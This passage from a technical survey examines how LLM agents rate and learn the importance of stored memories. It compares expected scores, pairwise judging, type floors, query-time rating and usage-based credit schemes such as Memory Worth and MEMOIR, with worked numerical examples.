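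Research on LLM judges provides quite good evidence for using the expected score instead of the most likely one. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the expected score did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. When models scored two answers separately on a scale of 1 to 9, using expected scores raised GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the better answer from 84.0% to 88.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Much of the gain came from ties. The most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and in those cases the expected scores were higher for the better answer about 70% of the time.

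Expected ratings should help when scores are compressed, since memories that were all rated 4 might have expected ratings of 3.7 or 4.4. However, the gain shrinks if the model reasons before it answers, because the probability is then largely concentrated on one number. For GPT-4o, a short explanation before the score cut the average spread of its probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. A developer who wants expected ratings should therefore also test a prompt that asks for the number straight away.

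### Comparing memories with each other

A program can show the model two memories and ask which one the agent is more likely to need, instead of asking for a number. This removes the need to define what each score means. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes paired comparisons as generally more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgement.

Comparisons can also reveal differences that coarse scores hide. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had identical scores. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly, it nearly always picked one answer, even though the prompt allowed a tie, and its choices identified the better answer more reliably than its separate scores had.

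However, a model's choice between two options isn't always evidence that they differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* used pairs of answers chosen to be close, with average scores 0.19 to 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, but the models still picked winners. GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer in first position on 21 of the 29 questions. A program can limit the effect of position by asking in both orders, which doubles the number of model calls.

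Comparison can also give irrelevant features more influence. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave the weaker answers distracting features that judges tend to like. Paired preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. Emotional wording could plausibly be such a feature in memories. If so, "Wei was furious about the printer again" might rank above the broken badge more often in a direct comparison than with separate ratings.

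The result that counts most against this repair comes from paper reviewing. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms* found that comparisons lost their advantage over absolute ratings after recalibration. They had placed the scores better on the scale but had not ordered the papers better. Retrieval depends mainly on the order, so if the same holds for memories, comparisons would improve it little more than a better-spread scale would.

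Pairwise comparison can also require many model calls, since a store of 1,000 memories contains 499,500 pairs. If the store is already in order, the program can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, which places a new memory with about ten comparisons, or 20 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. But this method relies on consistent judgments. Judges sometimes rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and then a memory's place depends on which comparisons the program made.

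Each memory needs only one comparison if every memory is compared with the same reference. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) finds that the choice of reference matters as much as the choice of judge, and recommends a middling one. A break-up would be a poor reference because it would be judged more important than almost every other memory.

Rating memories in batches can show the model that today's chat with a neighbour was the fifth, and one call covers perhaps ten memories. But the most important memory of a dull day may get a 10 just because the others in its batch matter less. Adding the same few reference memories to every batch should make ratings from different days more comparable. Ghafouri and Ferrara's retelling experiments suggest that competition within a prompt can change what a model favours, so a developer should repeat the audit after switching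 to batches.

The best format may depend on the model. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o did better when it compared answers directly (90.5%) than when it scored them separately (88.0%), but smaller models often did better with separate scores. Developers who rate every memory with a small model to save money may therefore lose accuracy if they switch to comparing memories in pairs.

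### Separate scores for separate qualities

A single rating combines largely unrelated reasons for remembering something. SF-AMS gives the model five weighted criteria, but the model returns only the total.

Suppose it judges a peanut allergy at 1.0 for stability, 0.8 for identity, 0.1 for usage, 0.5 for timeliness and 0.2 for emotion. With the prompt's weights, the total is

$$0.30(1.0)+0.25(0.8)+0.20(0.1)+0.15(0.5)+0.10(0.2)=0.615$$

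A hobby that the user often mentions, with values of 0.8, 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, gets an overall rating of 0.69. If the program stored the five values separately, a developer could see that the allergy scored lower only because it rarely comes up, and could change the weights without rating everything again. The list also omits the harm that forgetting would do, which is the main reason to remember an allergy.

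SF-AMS combines the model's score with fixed bonuses for the kinds of entity a memory mentions, such as a name or a date, and normalises the result. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent's model, removing the model's score lowered F1 on LoCoMo from 37.59 to 14.60 for questions that require combining several facts, and from 32.76 to 10.60 for open-domain questions. Removing the entity bonuses lowered F1 by similar amounts.

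This result looks like the strongest evidence that a model's importance score helps, but removing the score may have disrupted something else in the system. With only that score missing, SF-AMS did worse on open-domain questions than with no memory system at all (13.69), which is a bigger drop than losing a useful score should cause. The score also controls how quickly SF-AMS forgets a memory, so the drop may not come from ranking. Because the test removed the whole score, it can't show whether any of the five criteria deserves the weight it is given.

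A-MAC keeps its factors separate. It stores a memory $m$ if a weighted sum reaches a threshold $\theta$:

$$S(m)=w_1U+w_2C+w_3N+w_4R+w_5T\ \ge\ \theta$$

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights, which add up to 1, and the threshold to labelled conversations. Only utility needs a language model. The full system's F1 was 0.583.

| Factor | How A-MAC calculates it | F1 without it | Time per memory |
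|---|---|---|---|
| Utility ($U$) | A model rates likely future use | 0.560 | 2,580 ms |
| Confidence ($C$) | Word overlap with the conversation, to catch invented facts | 0.568 | 18 ms |
| Novelty ($N$) | Dissimilarity to the closest stored memory | 0.555 | 32 ms |
| Recency ($R$) | Decay since the user mentioned it | 0.570 | under 1 ms |
| Type ($T$) | Rules that favour preferences and identity over passing states | 0.476 | 14 ms |

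The model's rating takes 98% of the time but contributes less than a quarter as much as simple rules about the type of memory, so a developer with a limited budget has good reason to try the rules first.

A-MAC's results warrant some caution. At the lowest thresholds in the tuning data, it apparently stored every candidate and still had an F1 of 0.529, not far below the best value of 0.571. The paper also reports an F1 of 0.482 for the 127 personal test items and 0.338 for the 98 professional ones. These two groups make up the whole test set of 225, and the F1 of a combined set must lie between those of its parts, so the overall F1 can't be 0.583. At least one of these results must come from a different calculation or contain an error. The test also covers only decisions about what to store, so it doesn't show that the same factors would improve a ranking.

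### Floors for rules and safety facts

For some memories, the developer already knows that a low rating would be a mistake. The program can give each such type a floor $f$, a minimum that the model's rating $r$ can't undercut:

$$r'=\max(r,f_{\text{type}})$$

Safety constraints might get a minimum rating of 9 and standing instructions a minimum of 8. This adds little overhead if simple rules can recognise these types of memory, and it removes the effect of an occasional low rating.

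A floor on the rating doesn't guarantee retrieval, which also depends on recency and relevance. In the dinner example with equal weights, the sesame allergy needed a rating of 7 to enter the prompt, so a floor of 5 would have changed nothing. A-MAC's type factor guarantees even less, since it is only one term in a sum and low values elsewhere can outweigh it. The factor's large effect shows that type is informative, but it isn't evidence that a floor works.

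Reserving places in the retrieved results for each type of memory gives firmer protection. *Towards the "Digital Me"* retrieves the top ten memories from the user's profile and the top 25 from everyday events, so the memory of a quarrel can't displace a profile fact. Its formula also allows extra points for chosen types of memory, though the published demonstration doesn't test them. When a few rules must always apply, it is simpler still to keep them in the prompt permanently, as *Measure Before You Manage* does with instructions.

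All of this depends on recognising the memory's type. "I was in hospital after that satay" implies an allergy but contains none of the obvious words, so a keyword rule would probably miss it. Floors also become less useful as more memories receive them. If 60 memories share a floor of 8 and the prompt has room for ten, the ratings no longer help to choose among them. A floor also protects outdated rules as well as current ones, so the program needs a way to remove instructions the user has withdrawn.

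### The query that nobody knows yet

No repair applied when the agent stores a memory can guarantee that the rating will stay correct. *When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) describes storing a memory as a prediction that it will be useful, which can become wrong when the tasks or the facts change.

Even a perfect prediction of how often each memory will be needed leaves retrieval errors. Suppose that 30% of an assistant's conversations need the door code, another 25% need a project deadline, and the prompt has room for one memory. The best fixed ranking always puts the code first, and so fails every conversation that needs the deadline. The rating is an accurate average over conversations that need different things, so it has no noise, inflation or bias towards drama to correct. The relevance term can separate the two memories when the query mentions doors or deadlines, but not when the user writes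 "what should I know before tomorrow?"

Rating at query time avoids this limit. The program first finds perhaps 30 candidates by recency and relevance, then has the model rate them for the current request. If the prompt includes "book a dinner table", the model can use the request to rate a sesame allergy above a broken engagement. A bad rating also affects only one query, because the program doesn't store it.

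Rating memories at query time can take fewer calls than rating them at storage. An agent that stores 100 memories and answers 20 queries a day makes 100 calls if it rates each memory at storage, but only 20 if it rates all the candidates for a query in one call. With 30 candidates per query, rating them separately would take 600 calls. The delay is harder to avoid, because the user has to wait for ratings made at query time, whereas an agent can rate new memories in the background.

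The closest evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who got a modest gain by having a model read the question and then choose among candidates. Some of that gain may come from the keyword search results their method added to the candidate list.

The model can only rate the memories that the first search finds. If 30 memories about restaurants and bookings push the message about sesame out of the results, the assistant would still need a reserved place for allergies.

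## Can importance be learned from later use?

An agent that rates candidate memories afresh for every query discards each rating and learns nothing from past requests. It could learn from the logs, which record the memories the program put into each prompt and often whether the task then went well.

A developer can use this evidence to fit the weights of a scoring formula, so that it favours the kinds of memory that past tasks needed. The program can instead keep a separate value for each memory and revise it after each use. Most tests of these methods involve systems without model-assigned importance ratings, so they rarely show whether learning from use works better than the ratings.

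### Fitting weights to kept evidence

Chen and Cheng, whose *Learning What to Remember* shares its title with the retention study by Kang and colleagues, define a memory's value as a weighted sum of seven signals:

$$V(m)=\sum_i w_i f_i(m)$$

Their experiments used only the four signals that need no language model, usage log or profile of the user's values. A program computes emotional intensity from a text's words and structure. Reliability is higher for the user's statements than for the model's. User relevance is a message's similarity to the average of the user's messages, and goal relevance is its similarity to the agent's current goal. They set the other three signals, including usage history, to 0, so they learned the weights from evidence labels, not from records of retrieval.

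The test used 479 LongMemEval cases, each with a chat history of about 500 turns. The program kept the 30% of turns with the highest value, without seeing the question, and the researchers measured how much of the gold evidence those turns included. They fitted the weights on half of the cases, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The fitting started with every weight at 1, changed some of them at random, and kept a change if it increased the amount of gold evidence retained. No weight could fall below zero.

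| What decides which turns to keep | Gold evidence kept, question hidden | Gold evidence kept, question known |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mixture | 0.770 | 0.993 |
| Equal weights | 0.657 | 0.939 |
| User relevance | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| Reliability | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Recency | 0.368 | – |
| Chance | 0.300 | – |
| Goal relevance | 0.286 | 0.979 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.201 | 0.201 |

With the question hidden, the learned mixture beat equal weights by a gap with a 95% confidence interval of 0.091 to 0.149. The advantage shrank when the program could keep more turns, and when it could keep half of them, the best single signal did as well as the mixture. A small neural network using the same four signals kept 0.773, so a more flexible formula didn't help here.

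The weights may not suit other agents. LongMemEval's gold evidence consists largely of facts the user stated, which is why reliability got the largest weight, 0.64. A coding agent's most useful memories may be test results, which no user stated, and Chen and Cheng expect such an agent to need different weights. They also didn't use a model to answer the questions. To answer from the evidence, an agent has to keep it, find it and use it.

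### Worse than chance alone, but useful in a mixture

Choosing memories by emotion alone kept less of the gold evidence than choosing at random, yet emotion had the second-largest weight in the learned mixture, 0.55. This is possible because a signal's weight reflects what it adds to the other signals.

One plausible explanation is that the chatbot's replies contain a lot of emotional language and little gold evidence. Ranking by emotion alone would then fill the store with enthusiastic replies. Reliability separates the user's turns from the chatbot's, but it may not identify which of the user's turns matter. Emotion could help identify them. In this invented example, the agent can keep only one of four turns.

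| Turn | Reliability | Emotion | 0.64 × reliability + 0.55 × emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: "Sesame made my throat swell, I was terrified" (gold evidence) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| User: "OK, next question" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Chatbot: "What a fantastic idea!" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Chatbot: "I'm so sorry to hear that!" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.63 |

Emotion alone keeps the wrong turn, and reliability alone can't choose between the user's two turns. The mixture keeps the right one.

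But a positive weight doesn't prove that a signal helps. In a test with artificial data, Chen and Cheng added a misleading signal, and the fitting method left its weight at 1.01 because the other signals were enough to find all the gold evidence. They don't report results for the mixture without emotion, so emotion's contribution on LongMemEval is unknown. Weights also depend on how widely each signal varies, so a weight of 0.55 for emotion and 0.23 for user relevance doesn't mean that emotion contributed more than twice as much.

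The emotion score came from a word-based program, so none of this tests importance ratings directly. A model asked to rate poignancy would probably give "What a fantastic idea!" a low rating, because it describes no moving event.

### Scoring with the question in view

In the column for known questions, goal relevance measures similarity to the actual test question instead of to the topic of the ongoing session. That change alone raised its result from 0.286 to 0.979.

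Chen and Cheng argue that the higher figure measures retrieval rather than forgetting, since an agent that has to discard memories doesn't yet know what question it will be asked. They are right, and this applies to any test of importance ratings at storage. If a competing method has access to the question, the ratings will look useless even if they predict future need fairly well. Kang and colleagues' learned policy also had access to the current question, so its results aren't comparable with the 0.770 here.

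The known-question column is the closer match for an agent like those in Smallville, which keeps everything and ranks it when a query arrives. In that column, similarity alone left almost nothing for the other signals to improve. But the program was choosing about 150 turns, and choosing only ten memories to fit in a prompt is a much harder test. Questions that name their topic also make similarity look better than it would for a request like "book a dinner table".

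### A trained retriever for simulated characters

Hong and He (2025), in *Enhancing memory retrieval in generative agents through LLM-trained cross attention networks*, compared a learned method with a score that includes model-assigned importance. They simulated a text-only village in which GPT-3.5 played eight characters, such as a farmer, a doctor and a mayor. They trained a small network on 1,280 decisions from three simulated days.

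The network compares a vector for the character's situation with a vector for each memory, turns the matches into attention weights, and returns the five memories with the highest weights. During training, a language model scored these memories from 1 to 10 for how well they suited the situation, and did the same for the memories chosen by recency, importance and relevance. If $S$ is the network's score and $S'$ the older method's, the training loss is

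$$L=\max\left(-\log\left(1+\frac{S-S'}{10}\right),\,0\right)$$

The loss is zero once the network does as well as the older method, so training discourages worse choices but gives no extra reward for much better ones.

On a new simulated day, the judge model gave the network's memories an average score of 5.94 and the older method's 5.05. This comparison is partly circular, because the same model had supplied the training signal. Hong and He therefore added a test without a judge. Characters who had agreed to attend an event at a set time and place turned up 32.6% of the time with the network and 24.6% with the older method. The network did better in all five trials.

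The Generative Agents score can evidently be improved on even for simulated characters, which it was designed for. The importance ratings may not be the problem, since the network replaced all three of the score's terms at once. Even with the better retriever, the characters missed two thirds of the events they had agreed to attend.

### Counting successes and failures

Simsek proposes a record so simple that it needs only two numbers per memory. Memory Worth is the share of a memory's retrievals that ended in success:

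$$MW(m)=\frac{H^+(m)}{H^+(m)+H^-(m)}$$

After each task, the program increases each retrieved memory's $H^+$ if the task succeeded or its $H^-$ if it failed. If the program retrieved eight memories, it can add 1/8 to the count for each one. A memory that the agent has never retrieved gets a score of 0.5. The program needs both counts because 80 successes and 20 failures are much stronger evidence than 8 successes and 2 failures, although both give a score of 0.8.

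Simsek tested the rule in a simulation with 100 memories, each with a hidden usefulness between 0 and 1. In each episode, the program drew eight memories at random, and the probability of success was their average usefulness plus noise. The rank correlation between Memory Worth and true usefulness reached 0.66 after 2,000 episodes and 0.89 after 10,000.

By episode 2,000, the program had retrieved each memory about 160 times. An assistant that uses a door code once a week would need about three years to retrieve it that many times.

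Learning is slow because each memory has only a small effect on success. A memory with usefulness $U$ shares the prompt with seven others that average about 0.5, so its Memory Worth tends towards

$$\frac{U+7\times 0.5}{8}$$

which is 0.44 for a useless memory and 0.56 for a perfect one. The standard deviation of these values is about 0.036, while the chance error after $n$ retrievals is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The expected correlation is then

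$$\frac{0.036}{\sqrt{0.036^2+0.25/n}}$$

This gives 0.67 for 160 retrievals and 0.90 for 800, close to the results of the simulation. For ten retrievals it gives only 0.22.

The study compared Memory Worth with a system that values every memory at 0.5 forever, which has a correlation of 0 by construction. Simsek uses this baseline to represent systems that never learn from outcomes, but a model's importance ratings could easily do better than 0. It is not yet known whether Memory Worth would beat those ratings, or after how many retrievals.

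The rule did lower the score of an outdated fact. In a test with 20 real sentences and embedding-based retrieval, a statement about Czechoslovakia was correct for the first 100 episodes and wrong afterwards. Its Memory Worth fell from about 0.97 to 0.17 by episode 3,000, whereas an importance rating fixed at storage would not have changed. However, the tasks were scripted, and the program measured success by checking for keywords.

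### Raising importance after an answer

*MEMOIR* gives credit for apparent contribution to an answer instead of for being present at a success. After each answer, the program calculates the share of a memory's words that also occur in the answer:

$$\tau_i=\frac{|\text{words}(a)\cap\text{words}(m_i)|}{|\text{words}(m_i)|}$$

It then raises the memory's importance $I_i$:

$$I_i\leftarrow\min\left(1,\ I_i+\frac{0.30\,\tau_i}{\text{rank}_i+1}\right)$$

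Dividing by rank gives less credit to memories further down the retrieved list. The program makes this update only if the model was confident in its answer, with a geometric mean token probability of at least 0.80.

Importance then multiplies similarity in the next search. A memory that has reached the maximum importance scores up to twice what it otherwise would, but one that doesn't match the query at all gains nothing.

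Credit based on past retrieval creates the same loop as the restarting recency clock, because memories that the agent already retrieves have more chances to earn credit. The program counters this with a bonus for rarely tried memories, a method known from research on slot-machine-like choices as an upper confidence bound:

$$b_i=0.05\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+t)}{1+n_i}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of queries so far and $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has retrieved the memory. After 100 queries, a memory the agent has never retrieved gets a bonus of 0.107, and one it has retrieved 99 times gets 0.011. If the agent retrieves the new memory and it doesn't help, the memory gains no importance and its bonus shrinks immediately.

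The changes below are in percentage points and show how the share of gold evidence found among the top five memories changed on LoCoMo. Without learned importance, the same search found 58.82% of the gold evidence.

| How the program gives credit | Change in recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| For answers, without the bonus | +0.42 | −0.12 to 0.96 |
| For all its own answers, with the bonus | +1.13 | 0.21 to 2.05 |
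| For its confident answers, with the bonus | +1.50 | 0.41 to 2.59 |
| Using the known correct answers, with the bonus | +1.84 | 0.52 to 3.16 |

Credit alone had no clear effect. The researchers attribute the better results with the bonus to exploration, but they didn't directly test the difference between the first two rows. They also don't report a run with the bonus alone, so exploration may have produced most of the gain without any learning of importance.

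Confidence-checked credit raised recall by 7.17 points on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. The confidence interval is 2.40 to 11.94, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. According to the researchers, an early mention of where a relative lives can receive credit on one question and then be retrieved for another that needs the same link.

The confidence check also fails when a model is confidently wrong, because the program then raises the importance of the memories that supported the mistake. Asadolahi and colleagues found a similar inflation when agents grade their own work.

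### Should unused memories lose value?

*MEMOIR* lets a memory's importance increase but never decrease, because a fact can go unused for ten sessions and then become necessary. The paper reports that weakening old credit reduced multi-hop recall by 4.60 to 5.92 points.

That range covers three different changes. Letting importance decay with age lowered the score by 5.92 points, withholding credit until a memory had repeatedly proved useful lowered it by 4.60, and limiting how many memories could hold credit lowered it by 5.26.

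Over all questions, decay lowered recall by only 0.28 points. If more than about one in twenty questions were multi-hop, decay must have slightly improved recall on the others. An assistant that mostly answers simple questions about recent events might therefore lose little from decay.

If importance never falls, values will crowd near the maximum as an agent handles more queries, which brings back the problem of compression. A memory that comes first in the list each time and shares half of its words with each answer gains 0.075 per use, assuming that ranks start at 1. It reaches the maximum after 14 uses, and from then on it has the same importance as a memory that has helped 200 times.

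*MEMOIR* has a separate rule for outdated facts. When several model judgements agree that a newer memory contradicts an older one, the program retires the older memory and transfers half of its importance to the newer one. In a preliminary test, 24 such retirements prevented 68 of 82 retrievals of outdated memories and left overall recall practically unchanged.

Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton (2026), in *Weighted Memory Tree*, take the opposite approach and lower a memory's score when the program considers it for the prompt but doesn't choose it. The record of a successful action starts at 0.75 and that of a failed one at 0.30. After the $m$th missed selection in a row, the program multiplies the score by

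$$\rho^{\min(m,M)}$$

so each further miss costs more, up to a cap. Choosing the memory ends the streak but doesn't restore what it has lost. The mere passage of time has no effect, nor do searches in which the memory wasn't a candidate.

The paper doesn't give values for $\rho$ or $M$. With $\rho=0.9$ and $M=3$, for example, a successful action's score falls from 0.75 to 0.29 after four misses, slightly below that of a new failure.

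How harsh this penalty is depends on which memories count as candidates. Dao and colleagues admit nearly every active memory as a candidate and let a language model judge which ones are relevant. A memory of a sesame allergy would therefore lose value in every step the user spends on spreadsheets. It would lose nothing in those steps if the program considered only memories related to the task, such as memories about food when booking dinner. The researchers acknowledge that repeated non-selection may suppress useful memories.

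Their complete system answered 28.08% of text-only questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks, averaged over three small models. The best partial version answered 21.78%. The partial versions lacked all the score updates and the rules for suppressing parts of the memory store, so the gap doesn't show how much the penalty for missed selections contributed. Each question also started with an empty store, so the test measured how an agent manages its notes during one task. This is a much easier test of a forgetting rule than remembering a user for months.

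### Credit for bystanders

An agent usually retrieves several memories at once, so a good result doesn't show which of them helped. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Simsek measured how badly retrieving memories together affects Memory Worth. In a simulation, one memory had a true usefulness of 0.90 and another had 0.05. When the program always retrieved them together, both scored about 0.49 after 10,000 episodes. Retrieving the useful one without the other in 10% of episodes hardly helped (0.496 and 0.490), and a meaningful gap appeared only at 30%. The same problem occurred with real text. A sentence about reversing a Python list and one about Python list methods in general both reached 0.77, although only the first answered the questions. Their embeddings are similar, so the program kept retrieving them together.

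The word-overlap rule in *MEMOIR* should do better when a bystander is about a different topic, but it can fail when the two memories share one. Suppose an assistant has stored "The office door code is 2290" and later "The office door code has changed to 4417", and it correctly answers "The door code is 4417". The answer contains four of the eight words in the new memory, for a credit of 0.50, and four of the six in the old one, for 0.67. The outdated memory gets more credit unless its lower rank offsets the difference. Leaving out common words such as "the" and "is" would put the new memory ahead, but only by 0.60 to 0.50.

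Word overlap also misses memories that lead the assistant to rule something out. For example, an assistant with the memory "allergic to sesame" might avoid one restaurant and reply "I've booked a table at Luigi's for seven", which shares no words with the memory.

*MEMOIR* includes an alternative that removes one memory at a time and measures how much the answer changes. This could detect the allergy's effect, but it can miss two memories with the same content, because removing either one changes nothing. The removal method's credit correlated with successful retrieval at 0.493, compared with 0.447 for word overlap. But the researchers averaged the credit over all the memories retrieved for a query, so these correlations don't show whether the right memory got it. Their tests of merging memories, where the program had the correct answers to learn from, provide a more direct measure. In those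 tests, a memory's learned importance correlated with its usefulness as gold evidence at about 0.39.

Difficult tasks create another error, because a memory is rated lower after failures it couldn't have prevented. Simsek simulated specialist memories with a usefulness of 0.85 that the program retrieved only for hard tasks, where success was rare. The correlation between Memory Worth and true usefulness fell to −0.33, so ranking by Memory Worth was worse than ranking at random. Counting only the hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14. Instructions for restoring a damaged database might be rated poorly for the same reason, since the agent reads them only when something has already gone wrong.

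An agent can also fail because it ignores a good memory. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested tool-using agents on tasks whose facts had changed since an earlier episode. The agents acted on a correctly retrieved value only 55% of the time. If success depends on using that value, a correct memory would end up with a Memory Worth of about 0.55.

Comparing runs with and without a memory assigns credit more reliably, but it requires additional model calls. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) makes these comparisons with the rest of the context held fixed. It finds that a memory's usefulness depends on the task, and that the result for a given memory and task can change with the measurement conditions. A single learned score per memory therefore has the same limit as a single rating, since neither varies with the task. *UpliftMem* (2026) scores whole sets of memories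 by how much they improve the agent's execution of a task, and runs extra trials where the results are most likely to improve later retrieval.

### Facts with little history

Importance can't be learned from use until the agent has used a memory. Each question in LongMemEval comes with a new memory store, so there is no earlier use to learn from. *MEMOIR* found 86.60% of the needed context on this benchmark, compared with 86.40% for plain cosine similarity.

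A rare but critical fact can lack history for years. If the assistant misses the sesame allergy, as in the earlier dinner example, and the dinner goes badly, Memory Worth lowers the value of the two memories the assistant retrieved instead. The allergy memory stays at 0.5, even though its absence caused the problem. It gains a little relative to the other two, but it may take several bad dinners to change what the assistant retrieves.

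Starting at 0.5 also puts a new memory at a disadvantage when the store is full of memories with good records. In Simsek's test with real text, the retrieval score was 0.6 times similarity plus 0.4 times Memory Worth. A new memory would need a similarity 0.18 higher to match the score of one whose Memory Worth had reached 0.77.

The exploration bonus in *MEMOIR* is too small to close a large gap in retrieval scores. Suppose the allergy memory has a rescaled similarity of 0.3 to a booking request, while the memory about window tables has a similarity of 0.6 and an importance of 0.5. Before the smaller terms are added, the allergy memory scores 0.3 and the window-table memory scores 0.9. The bonus adds at most 0.107 after 100 queries and 0.152 after 10,000. It helps untried memories that were already close to the cutoff, but all untried memories get the same bonus. A much larger bonus would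 bring in rare facts more often, along with a lot of irrelevant text.

Chance also affects Memory Worth more when a memory has been retrieved only a few times. If the agent retrieves the allergy once and the task fails for an unrelated reason, the allergy's Memory Worth drops to 0, the lowest possible value. Simsek suggests waiting for a minimum number of retrievals before acting on the value, or adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts, which would raise the allergy's value to 0.33.

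Neither correction accounts for how much harm a failure does. Memory Worth counts a trip to hospital and a wrongly formatted date as one failure each, and word overlap doesn't measure harm.

A developer could combine the two sources of information by using the model's rating as the starting value and letting experience gradually replace it. If $r$ is the rating rescaled from 0 to 1 and $k$ is the number of retrievals it should count for, the value is

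$$v=\frac{kr+H^+}{k+H^++H^-}$$

*Memory as Belief* (2026) describes a similar but more elaborate system, tested on reasoning and coding tasks. The system predicts a range of possible values for each memory in the current task and revises this prediction based on the outcome.

Suppose $k$ is 20, each retrieval counts as 1, and the model rated both the allergy and the engagement 0.9. After one success and one failure, the allergy has a value of 0.86. After 40 successes and 60 failures, the engagement has a value of 0.48. The formula keeps the allergy's value high and corrects the engagement's. But with the rating of 3 out of 10 from the dinner example, the allergy would start at 0.22 and reach only 0.25 after the same two retrievals, because the rating counts ten times as much as the history.
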